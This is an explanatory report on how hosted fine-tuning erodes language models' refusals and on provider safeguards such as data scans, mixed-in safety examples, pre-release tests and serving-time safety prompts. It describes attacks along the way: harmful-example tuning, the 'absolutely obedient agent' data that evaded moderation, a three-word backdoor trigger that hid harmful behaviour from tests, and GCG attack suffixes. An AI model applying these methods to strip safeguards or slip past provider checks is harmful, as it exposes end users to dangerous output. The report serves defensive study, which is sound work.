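# Safety Prompts and Activation Steering as Safeguards for Hosted Fine-Tuning Services

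## How hosted fine-tuning works and why it weakens refusals

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a comparatively small set of examples to make it better at one job, such as answering in a company's house style or turning plain questions into database queries. In a hosted fine-tuning service, a company (the provider) runs this training on its own servers. The customer sends examples, the provider trains a copy of its model on them, and the customer builds a product on the result. The customer can use the fine-tuned model only through the provider's programming interface (API) and never receives the weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending such services, names OpenAI and Mistral as examples.

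Before offering a model for fine-tuning, providers train it to refuse harmful requests. Tuning then weakens those refusals, sometimes even when the customer's examples contain nothing harmful. A provider can inspect the examples and reject bad ones. Once the tuned model is in use, the provider can also add a safety prompt (text that tells the model to refuse harmful requests), apply activation steering (adding a vector to the numbers the model computes internally), or run a request classifier (a separate network that catches harmful requests). Whether these later measures can replace inspecting the examples depends on how a tuning job runs and how tuning affects refusals.

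### One job, from upload to served model

A fine-tuning job starts from a model already trained to refuse harmful requests. The simplest form of this training uses pairs of a harmful request and a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a question about making a bomb, paired with "Sorry, I cannot help you." Developers usually add preference training, which pushes the model toward responses that human raters prefer.

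The customer supplies a file of records, each containing a user message and the response the customer wants. A record usually also includes a system prompt, which gives the customer's standing instructions for its product ("You are a tutor for high school students"). Microsoft requires the file in JSONL format, with one record per line, and makes the training settings optional (*Create a fine-tuning job*). The provider can first act when it receives the file, by scanning the records, dropping some of them or refusing the job.

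Training looks for the weight change Δ that minimises the sum, over all records, of −log p(*a* | *s*, *u*; θ + Δ), where *s*, *u* and *a* are the system prompt, user message and wanted response in one record, and θ is the starting model's weights. Minimising this sum makes the customer's responses as probable as possible given the customer's prompts, but the sum has no term for safety.

A common way to keep Δ small is to use an adapter. In the LoRA method, each chosen weight matrix W stays frozen and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that LoRA usually trains less than 1% of the parameters. Customers may not know which method a commercial service uses. When Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's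 interface for *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, it offered "supervised fine-tuning" without specifying the method. They could set only the batch size, the random seed and the number of epochs (passes through the data). OpenAI controlled everything else, and a provider with that control can mix refusals into the customer's data or change the training objective.

Third, the provider tests the model before release. In the log of one OpenAI job, reproduced by Fraser and colleagues, training started at 14:03 and the new model existed by 14:45. OpenAI then spent 13 minutes evaluating it against its usage policies before letting the customer use it.

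The fourth point is serving, when an end user types a message into the customer's product. The provider's software joins the message to the customer's system prompt and places both inside a prompt template, a fixed wrapper of markers that tells the model where the user's turn begins and ends. The customer controls the system prompt but not the template. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that the choice of template affects how much refusal behaviour survives tuning. Because the model runs on the provider's machines, the provider can change the text, read or alter the model's activations, and withhold the answer.

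Serving is also the only one of the four points where the provider can still act after the job has finished. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, but existing tuned models will stay available until OpenAI retires their base models. Screening the data comes too late for a model that has already been tuned, unless the provider is willing to retrain or withdraw it.

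### The 2023 result and its successors

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API and Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines, then tested each on 330 harmful requests.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo for five epochs on ten examples, each pairing a harmful request with a compliant answer, raised its harmful-response rate on 330 requests from 1.8% to 88.8%. This cost less than $0.20. Ten examples raised Llama's rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, and a hundred raised it to 80.0%.

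The next experiment used ten examples without any toxic content. Some taught the model that it was now an "absolutely obedient agent", and others had it carry out innocent requests after a fixed, eager opening phrase. After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached a harmfulness rate of 87.3%. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor a GPT-4 judge had flagged any of the ten.

The last experiment involved no attack at all. Qi and colleagues used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, for a single epoch:

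| Starting model | Tuning data | Harmful-response rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Those models are old, but Fraser and colleagues repeated the harmless-data experiment in 2025 with Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, using versions of Alpaca and Dolly without safety-related questions. They ran each combination of model and dataset five times with different random seeds, and harmful responses rose substantially in every combination. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to repositories with the names of the pretrained releases that had no instruction tuning, so the models may have had little refusal training before the experiment.

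When the same group tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same data through OpenAI's own service, the model instead became safer on average. They suspect that OpenAI has added safeguards, which they could not inspect. That would be good for customers, but it would also mean that outsiders can no longer measure the effect of tuning alone on that service.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe, but does not always do so. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey with its own experiments, found that purely harmless examples can compromise instruction-tuned models, and that attack results depend heavily on the model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned four small open models on ordinary tasks. The rate of harmful responses rose from 9.4% to 17.1% in Llama-3.2-1B after training on yes-or-no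 reading questions, but fell from 27.0% to 8.5% in Qwen-3-4B after training on school mathematics. A provider therefore cannot tell from the harmlessness of the data whether the rate will rise or fall, and has to measure each tuned model.

### Why so little training does so much

The best-supported explanation concerns the first few tokens of a response (the word fragments a model produces one at a time). *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that standard refusal training mostly changes how a response opens. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the paper's harmful test requests. The paper also found that, compared token by token on harmful answers, chat models differed strongly from the pretrained models they came from over the first few tokens and much less after that.

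In one experiment, researchers forced a pretrained Llama-2-7B with no refusal training to begin its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", and its harmful-response rate dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. The model had already learned in pretraining that text usually continues an apology like this with a refusal. In another experiment, they gave the refusal-trained chat model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

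A customer's training file consists almost entirely of requests followed by compliant answers, and the training objective makes compliance more probable. When the examples are harmful, the refusal-trained model assigns very low probability to the opening tokens of the target answers, so those tokens produce the largest errors and the largest weight updates. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found that its harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% before tuning to 22.4% after two update steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

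They then tested the explanation with a modified training objective that kept the first five tokens close to the starting model's behaviour and left later tokens nearly unconstrained. After fine-tuning on the same kind of harmful data, the rate was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. After fine-tuning on a harmless dialogue-summarising task, it was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summary quality score was only slightly lower (50.1 against 51.7). A hosted provider is well placed to use this measure at the second point of control.

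The explanation is weaker for harmless data. In the same tests, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, Google's refusal-trained model, went only from 1.8% to 2.0% after ordinary tuning on the summarising task, and Qi and colleagues say only that early tokens "may" play an important role here. However, one result from Fraser and colleagues fits the explanation. Llama-3.2-1B was far less harmful after tuning on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions than after tuning on the answers supplied with those datasets. Presumably the model already gave its own answers high probability, so training changed little.

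More recent refusal training has not clearly fixed the underlying weakness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training scheme with standard preference training. On the paper's measure of how strongly unsafe text is suppressed, the staged scheme scored 9.0 over token positions 20 to 100, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. This indicates that standard training suppresses unsafe text much less than it could after the opening tokens.

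If a model without any refusal training behaves well once its first words are right, then by correcting only the start of each response at serving time, a provider could recover much of the safe behaviour that fine-tuning removed.

### Three kinds of customer

How much a safeguard must withstand depends on who ordered the tuning. The first kind of customer has harmless data, wants its product to refuse harmful requests, and would be embarrassed to learn that it had stopped doing so. In 2023, Qi and colleagues gave the hypothetical example of a tutoring chatbot for high school students that had lost its refusals without anyone noticing. The danger comes from end users, who don't know about the tuning.

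A careless customer uploads harmful examples by accident, perhaps because nobody read the old conversations it exported. Nguyen and colleagues note that harmful data can arrive "intentionally or unintentionally". In their tests on mathematics data with harmful examples fixed at 20%, larger files gave better accuracy but a less safe model. A careless customer can therefore do real damage, but does not resist efforts to repair the model.

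The hostile customer wants to remove the model's refusals. This customer picks the training data, writes the system prompt, can also play the end user, and will adapt to any safeguard it can detect. It can get past a test before release, for example. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful requests that each ended in three nonsense words and were paired with compliant answers, plus 100 ordinary examples of refusal. The tuned model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of plain test requests, low enough to look safe, but to 63.3% when the three words were added.

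### How researchers count harmful responses

The harmful-response rate is the fraction of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. Many papers call it the attack success rate. Papers measure it differently because researchers choose their own test requests and their own judge, normally another language model, to evaluate the answers.

| Work | Test requests | Judge | What counts as harmful |
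|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | 330, written from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses | GPT-4 | The top score on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 520 from the AdvBench set, or 400 from their own DirectHarm4 | GPT-4 | The top score on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Fraser and colleagues | 440 from the SORRY-Bench set | A Mistral model tuned on 2,640 labelled answers | Substantial help with the request |
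| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 1,840 from four sets | Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier | An answer classed as unsafe |

Measured safety can depend heavily on the test requests. Lyu and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on school mathematics and, with one of their templates, measured attack success rates of 4.55% on AdvBench and 46.42% on DirectHarm4, using the same tuned model and judge for both. DirectHarm4 is harder because its creators chose four categories of request that tuned models tend to answer. The choice of test set can even determine whether tuning appears to improve or reduce safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that, after mathematics tuning, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than its starting model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set.

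Results also depend on the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the same outputs for harmfulness with Llama Guard and for compliance with the SORRY-Bench judge. The compliance rates were generally higher, because a model can respond to a harmful request without refusing and still say nothing dangerous. For the smallest Llama model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions, with harmfulness falling over further training while compliance rose.

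Llama Guard also misclassified broken output. After Qwen-3-4B was tuned on multiple-choice questions, it tended to answer safety questions with a single letter. Llama Guard classed many of these harmless letters as unsafe, and the model's measured rate of unsafe responses was 48.7%, up from 27.0% before tuning.

Harmful-response rates also vary by chance between training runs. Fraser and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the same data with five random seeds, and in the most extreme case the rate ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed. A five-point gain from a single run is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.

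The usable comparison for judging a safeguard is within one paper, between the starting model, the tuned model, and the tuned model with the safeguard, using the same requests and the same judge, preferably over several runs. Comparing one paper's 3% harmful-response rate with another's 10% tells a reader almost nothing. The rate also means little without the share of harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake, because a model that refuses everything scores zero, as Fraser and colleagues point out.

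## Screening or blocking customers' training data

A provider can try to prevent the damage before a tuned model is deployed, instead of repairing the model while it answers end users. It can scan the customer's examples and refuse to train on a bad file, mix its own safety examples into the training, test the finished model and withhold it if it fails, or stop selling fine-tuning. Serving-time restoration would have to replace these measures, most of which the large providers already use in different combinations.

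### Before, during and after training

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* gives the clearest public description of a scan. Before training starts, Microsoft checks the customer's file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds such content above a severity level that Microsoft sets and customers cannot change, the whole job fails. Microsoft does not charge for the failed job, and it sends the customer a message naming the categories it found.

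OpenAI also rejects whole files. In an error message that a customer copied into the developer forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, OpenAI gives two possible reasons. Either the file contains "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or it is an attempt to create model outputs that violate them. "Too many" suggests that OpenAI tolerates bad examples up to some threshold. The second reason may mean that OpenAI also judges the file as a whole.

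Scanning leaves the training itself alone. Mixing in safety examples adds the safety term that the ordinary training objective lacks. If the provider draws a fraction λ of the training examples from its own safety collection, training minimises

(1 − λ) × (average error on the customer's examples) + λ × (average error on the safety examples)

and every update that makes refusals less probable now raises the second term.

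Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers this to customers who tune its Nova models. In Amazon's guide to supervised fine-tuning, a sample recipe draws half of the training mix from the customer's data and half from Amazon's own. Only 1% of Amazon's half comes from the category "rai", for responsible AI, so λ is about 0.5%. The customer can raise this share or leave Amazon's data out. Amazon recommends training on the finished Nova model without mixing for customers who care only about performance on their own task. Such a customer could easily be one who means no harm but whose model stops refusing harmful requests without anyone noticing.

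OpenAI and Microsoft also test tuned models before release. OpenAI assesses each model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions, sexual content involving minors, and advice on illicit acts. Each category has its own unpublished pass threshold. If too many test examples fail in any one category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. A log in the forum thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* includes the name of one such evaluation, which suggests that OpenAI checks refusals directly and has revised the check at least twice. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and scores the answers for the same four kinds of harm that it looks for in the training data.

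### What each provider states

Google's documentation has much less information about screening training data. Google Cloud's overview of supervised tuning for Gemini lists limits on file size and the number of examples and describes ways to evaluate the result, but it doesn't mention moderating the examples or testing the tuned model for safety. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, a later guide whose sample code tunes Gemini 3.5 Flash, includes an optional evaluation that the customer configures, and its sample metric is fluency. Google may well screen files without announcing it, but a customer or regulator could not tell from these pages.

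AWS recommends that customers validate their files before a Nova job, but *Data preparation* describes the purpose as catching formatting issues. Amazon supplies safety benchmarks for tuned models, and customers are responsible for testing and for deciding whether the results are good enough. Amazon also claims to use "a robust adaptation method" that keeps changes to the built-in protections small, but it doesn't explain the method.

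Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) makes a similar claim. It announced fine-tuning for the company's smallest Claude 3 model through Bedrock, the AWS service for hosted models, and promised that the technique preserves the model family's low risk of harmful outputs. The announcement gives no measurement to support this claim, and one is needed because researchers have often seen refusals weaken after tuning.

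If a host of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) rejects a customer, the customer can run the same training elsewhere. Microsoft added fine-tuning for one such model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, in May 2025. Its description of the safety checks names only OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4), so it is unclear whether Llama jobs go through the same scan and test.

Some of these companies also apply safeguards while the tuned model is answering. By default, Amazon checks Nova's responses with a second model, which AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings* calls an "output model". Customers with an approved business use can relax some of its settings, though controls such as those protecting children stay fixed. Amazon recommends that these customers start from a version of Nova that has had no safety training yet. That version has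 no refusals to restore, so safety depends almost entirely on the runtime controls. AWS also runs automated classifiers for harmful content on customised Nova models that customers deploy through its SageMaker hosting service, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*.

Google offers content filters for Gemini, but Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* states that they "don't directly influence the model's behavior" and refers customers to system instructions for that. *Enhance Gemini model security with content filters and system instructions* (Ahmed and Iyer, 2025), by two Google product managers, recommends using both. This advice is the closest any of the four companies comes to a safety prompt, but it is general guidance for Gemini customers, not text that Google itself adds to a tuned model's requests.

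OpenAI's request classifiers do not cover the models it lists for supervised fine-tuning, which all belong to the older GPT-4.1 family. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system that sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk, currently concentrating on biology and chemistry. OpenAI warns organisations that repeatedly make high-risk requests and cuts off their access if they continue, usually after seven days. For tuned models, the same page mentions only safety checks on the models themselves and links to the test in 13 categories.

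| Provider | Scan of the customer's examples | Safety examples mixed in | Safety test before release | Documented measure at serving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, rejects the file | Not mentioned | Yes, in 13 categories | Request classifiers for GPT-5 and later, which are not open to supervised tuning |
| Microsoft | Yes, rejects the job | Not mentioned | Yes, in four categories | Content filters, adjustable with approval |
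| Google Cloud | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Content filters on Gemini output |
| Amazon (Nova) | Format check | Optional | Benchmarks for the customer to run | Moderation of responses, adjustable with approval |

As far as their published guides show, none of the four providers adds its own safety prompt to a tuned model's requests or steers the model's activations. A provider could do either without telling anyone, and might prefer to, since hostile customers will try to work around safeguards they know about. But outsiders have to treat both methods as research proposals for now.

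### OpenAI closes its service

The bluntest option is to refuse tuning, and OpenAI is doing so in stages. OpenAI sets out the schedule on its page of model retirements:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer create one |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days lost the ability to create jobs |
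| 6 January 2027 | No self-serve customer can create a job |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down, along with their mini versions and the models tuned from them |

Tuned models follow the shutdown schedule of their starting models, so a customer that tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of January 2027 will have less than two weeks to use the tuned model. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, but does not specify whether this includes tuned versions.

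In an email to developers, OpenAI said it was ending self-serve fine-tuning because fewer uses now require it. The email, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), argues that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for the prompt-based approach and has an interest in this explanation, but the quotation is OpenAI's own. A customer who posted part of the email on the forum, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. Neither account mentions safety problems such as lost refusals or abuse by customers.

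The closure will still prevent customers from stripping the refusals from an OpenAI model through the self-serve platform after January 2027, which no filter can guarantee. But customers who still need tuning will go elsewhere. Google's and Anthropic's models remain available for it, as Sawers notes, and so do open-weight models, which customers can tune with no provider watching. Microsoft has kept GPT-4o tuning open longer than OpenAI did, advertising itself as the only remaining provider from April 2026. It plans to keep tuned GPT-4o models running until 31 March 2027, more than two months after OpenAI's own shutdown.

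Safeguard designers can therefore use OpenAI's practice as a record of what one large provider thought adequate, but it will soon no longer be in operation. The providers that still sell fine-tuning will have to decide whether to restore safety behavior at serving time.

### What a scan catches and whom it turns away

Scanning works best on the crudest attack, a short file in which every line pairs a harmful request with a compliant answer. A scan that recognised most of the lines in the ten-example file of 2023 would have stopped that job. It would also catch harmful examples in old conversations that a customer exported without reading. Rejection is a minor inconvenience for that customer, who can clean up the file and try again.

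Harmful examples in a category the scan omits may weaken the model's refusals in every category. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), written by members of the team behind the 2023 experiments, reports that the tuned model answered requests for bomb instructions and malware code although the team had never trained it on those tasks. The brief concludes that tuning on a few harmful examples "broadly removes the model's safety guardrails" instead of teaching particular bad behaviours. Microsoft's scan covers violence, sex, hatred and self-harm, with no obvious place for malware or fraud. A file of working phishing emails contains none of the four, but on this account it could still weaken refusals in all of them. The test before release uses the same four categories, but it would have some chance of catching this general damage because it examines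 the model's behaviour rather than the file.

There is also a statistical problem. Suppose a scan wrongly flags one harmless example in a thousand, and suppose these errors are independent. If a single flag sank a job, a harmless file of 1,000 examples would fail with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Google accepts text files of up to ten million examples, and at that size the same scan would produce about 10,000 false flags. A workable scan therefore has to tolerate some flagged examples, and that tolerance gives harmful ones room to pass. (The one-in-a-thousand rate is only for illustration. OpenAI and Microsoft give no detection or false-rejection rates on the pages that describe their checks.)

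In practice the errors are not independent either, because they cluster in files about sensitive subjects. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) described a job that failed because the scan had flagged 70 examples for violence. Her organisation was building a classifier and needed those examples, so deleting them would not have helped. Microsoft had already approved its request to modify the content filters on deployed models, but that approval did not cover the training scan. Anthropic demonstrated fine-tuning with a model that moderates internet comments, including insults, threats and explicit content, and accuracy rose from 81.5% to 99.6%. A strict scan for harmful text would presumably reject the training data for that kind of product, so the customers most likely to face false rejections are people building safety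 tools.

In the thread quoted above and in *Fine-tuning blocked*, customers reported that OpenAI rejected their files although its public moderation model flagged none of the examples. One commenter complained that their data set was blocked a month after they built it. These reports are anecdotes, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the files were as clean as their owners believed. If they were, the internal scan is either stricter than the public one or looks for something else, perhaps patterns across the file that no single line reveals. OpenAI's message does not identify the offending lines, whereas Microsoft's lists samples by line number. That helps honest customers fix their files, but would equally help hostile ones learn what to reword.

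The evidence on missed detections is better, though old and small. In 2023 the "absolutely obedient agent" examples got past both OpenAI's moderation tool and a GPT-4 judge. OpenAI has had three years to improve its scan, and the second reason given in its error message may be aimed at such files. But *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) still treats data sets that look completely harmless as a particular concern, along with models that behave well until they see a trigger known only to the attacker.

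### What a perfect filter would leave

Even a filter that removed every harmful example, including the disguised ones, and rejected no honest customer would leave the tuned models less reliable than the starting models. In the 2023 tests, such a filter would have stopped the deliberate attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but ordinary training on Alpaca would still have raised the model's harmful-response rate to almost six times its starting level. Fraser and colleagues, and later Li and colleagues, found that harmless data caused similar damage in other models.

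A stricter filter is an unattractive way to remove the harmless examples that make a model less safe. The damage likely comes from the compliant answers in those examples, which are what customers upload. A filter that rejected such answers would turn away much of the service's business. It would also reject many files that do no harm, since fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes makes a model safer.

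Mixing in safety examples addresses this part of the problem because it works whatever the customer's data contains. But it has to happen during training, so it can't protect a model that customers are already using, and Amazon leaves the choice to customers who may not know they need it. Li and colleagues sorted attacks and defences by whether they act before, during or after tuning, and found that a defence rarely worked against attacks from another phase. This is another reason not to rely on a data scan alone or a serving-time measure alone.

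Testing the model before release is the only existing check that can detect damage from harmless data, because it measures the model directly. It is less clear what customers should do when their model fails. Microsoft tells them to review the training data and resubmit, which is poor advice when the data is harmless. OpenAI more helpfully suggests adding training data aimed at the failed categories, though this leaves customers to write safety examples that the provider could have mixed in. Neither company documents a way to release the model with an extra safeguard attached.

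The result of a safety test can also change when the customer has changed nothing. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reported that a model failed the safety test even though it was tuned with the same data, random seed and settings that had passed before. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying. The customer's data consisted of data analysis questions answered with plans for the analysis. An honest customer in that position cannot use its trained model and has no harmful examples to delete.

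## Adding a safety prompt when the tuned model is served

A provider that doesn't want to withhold such a model could release it with a safety prompt, and could add the same prompt to models that customers tuned long ago. But a safety prompt is much less effective if the customer's training records also contained it.

Lyu and colleagues showed this in 2024 and proposed a rule they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", in which the model's owner tunes it without a safety prompt and adds one only when the model is served. This goes against the usual advice in machine learning to keep the serving format as close as possible to the training format.

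### The experiment with school mathematics

Lyu and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, for six epochs with each of three random seeds. They compared several prompt templates, and two matter most here. The plain chat template puts the maths problem between the markers that Llama 2 expects around a user's message. The other template also adds Meta's recommended safety prompt before the problem. This prompt begins "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and forbids harmful, toxic or illegal content.

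They tested every tuned model in both formats. They measured accuracy on GSM8K's test problems and took the harmful requests from DirectHarm4, which has 100 requests each about malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. The requests are blunt, with no trick wording, so a well-trained model should refuse them easily.

| Tuned with | Served with | Maths accuracy | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
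| Not tuned | Plain template | 20.32% | 2.75% |
| Not tuned | Safety prompt | 6.52% | 0.00% |
| Plain template | Plain template | 33.39% | 11.00% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 33.51% | 18.08% |
| Safety prompt | Plain template | 31.59% | 6.83% |
| Plain template | Safety prompt | 30.00% | 1.08% |

Tuning and serving with the plain template quadrupled the harmful-response rate. Using the safety prompt for both tuning and serving produced an even higher rate, 18.08%. With the prompt only at serving, the rate was 1.08%, and the model kept about three quarters of the accuracy it had gained from tuning.

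Stopping training earlier can also limit harmful responses, but it generally lowers accuracy. Lyu and colleagues measured the models after each of six training epochs and found that accuracy and harmful responses generally rose together when training and serving used the same prompt format. When the safety prompt was added only at serving, the harmful-response rate stayed low throughout.

### Why the mismatch protects

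If every record in the customer's file includes the safety prompt, each one shows the prompt followed by a compliant answer, so the model learns to comply when it sees the prompt. If the records leave the prompt out, training never directly changes how the model responds to it. Training still weakens the prompt's effect somewhat, because the same weights handle inputs with and without it, but the model keeps most of its association between the prompt and caution.

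The fifth row of the table is the best evidence for this account. The model tuned with the safety prompt was more harmful when served with the prompt (18.08%) than without it (6.83%), which is hard to explain unless the damage is tied to the format of the training data.

Changing the format is not enough by itself, though. Lyu and colleagues also used the Alpaca template, which introduces each request with a line of neutral instruction. A model tuned with this template, inside Llama's chat markers, had a harmful-response rate of 46.42% when served the same way and 8.08% when served with the plain template. But a model tuned with the plain template had a higher rate when served with Alpaca's template (20.50%) than with the plain one (11.00%). The content of the new text matters too, and a safety prompt both changes the format and instructs the model to refuse harmful requests.

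A larger mismatch between tuning and serving also seems to protect better, but less of what the model learned carries over. When Lyu and colleagues tuned the model on raw text without chat markers, then served it with markers and a safety prompt, the harmful-response rate was at most 0.42%. Accuracy was about 24%, compared with 30% for the model tuned in the chat format.

They admit that they don't understand the mechanism well. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) offers a clue. It studies distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, and examines the small model's refusal direction, the direction in its internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Training with chat markers shifted this direction from its position in the starting model and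 blurred the separation, while training without them largely preserved both. If the same holds for ordinary tuning, the model can still recognise a harmful request in a format that the customer's data did not use.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, with a safety prompt and tested it without one, and it became safer. This appears to contradict the findings above because the training was different. It rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests when the prompt was present, and the refusals carried over to requests without it. A customer's file instead trains the model to comply when the prompt is present. Latif and colleagues put the prompt in training because users of open models can't be relied on to add one, but a hosted provider can add it when serving the model.

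### Other models and other data

Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they tuned through OpenAI's API. They also tuned Llama on two more datasets: ChatDoctor, a set of conversations between patients and doctors, and 600,000 records from OpenOrca, a collection of general questions with worked answers. These are the harmful-response rates on DirectHarm4:

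| Model and data | Starting model, plain | Starting model, safety prompt | Plain in tuning and serving | Safety prompt in both | Safety prompt at serving only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 2.75% | 0.00% | 11.00% | 18.08% | 1.08% |
| Llama, OpenOrca | 2.75% | 0.75% | 36.25% | 21.50% | 2.50% |
| Llama, ChatDoctor | 4.50% | 1.05% | 3.05% | 3.75% | 1.50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 27.25% | 0.75% | 22.75% | 27.00% | 4.50% |
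| Mistral, GSM8K | 50.00% | 4.50% | 77.25% | 48.00% | 19.00% |

In every row, the safety prompt worked best when the training data had not contained it. Outside the original Llama experiment, the prompt reduced task performance little or not at all. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 72.40% of the maths problems with the prompt and 72.71% without it, and Mistral did slightly better with it.

However, the prompt did not always restore the starting model's behaviour. The tuned Mistral still answered 19% of the harmful requests, a poor result for a public product and four times the rate of the untuned Mistral with the same prompt.

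The safety prompt lowered the tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 22.75% to 4.50%. This was not a repair of damage from tuning, because under the plain template the rate was already 27.25% before tuning. The prompt also reduced harmful answers in the untuned model, and by more. A stricter comparison is between the untuned and tuned models with the prompt in place, where the rate rose from 0.75% to 4.50%.

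Only the Llama models tuned on GSM8K were trained more than once. Given the variation between runs that Fraser and colleagues measured, the small differences for ChatDoctor are weak evidence. The differences for OpenOrca and Mistral are probably too large to be noise.

All three models date from 2023, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is a side experiment in which Budathoki and colleagues ran ordinary fine-tuning on three models from 2024, with and without chat markers in the training data, and always served the tuned models with markers. On the HarmBench test set, Qwen2.5-3B went from 17.69% to 31.94% after tuning with markers, but only to 17.75% without them. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern (12.18% to 22.50% with markers, 12.19% without). Results for Gemma-2-2B were mixed. Leaving out the markers helped on SORRY-Bench,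 where the rate was 28.71% instead of 53.18%, but hurt on HarmBench, where it was 20.37% instead of 13.25%.

In that experiment, the protection greatly reduced the usefulness gained from tuning. Budathoki and colleagues scored usefulness by how closely answers overlapped with reference answers, and the models tuned without markers improved about one-sixth to one-half as much as the others. They did not test a safety prompt, so the experiment supports only the part of the rule about mismatch.

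There is also some recent evidence that safety prompts themselves help. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes a test of a safety-oriented system prompt on three reasoning models that no customer had tuned. The prompt made all three safer against requests whose harm only emerges when the model combines scattered pieces of information. Its effect on refusals of harmless but sensitive requests varied from model to model. Safety prompts therefore still have some effect on newer models, and format mismatch still has some effect on fairly new ones, but a provider would have to test the combination on its own models.

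### Disguised harmful requests

Most of these tests used blunt requests. Lyu and colleagues also tried two kinds of request that are harder to refuse, and the safety prompt worked less well on one of them.

The first test used attack strings from GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an optimisation program that searches for a string of characters that, when appended to a harmful request, makes an affirmative answer as probable as possible. Lyu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests with strings that other researchers had optimised against the untuned Llama model. The untuned model answered 4% of them harmfully with the plain template and 2% with the safety prompt. After tuning on GSM8K with the plain template, the model answered 36.67% harmfully with that template and 15.00% with the safety prompt. The safety prompt cut the tuned model's rate by more than half, but left it more than seven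 times as high as the untuned model's rate with the same prompt.

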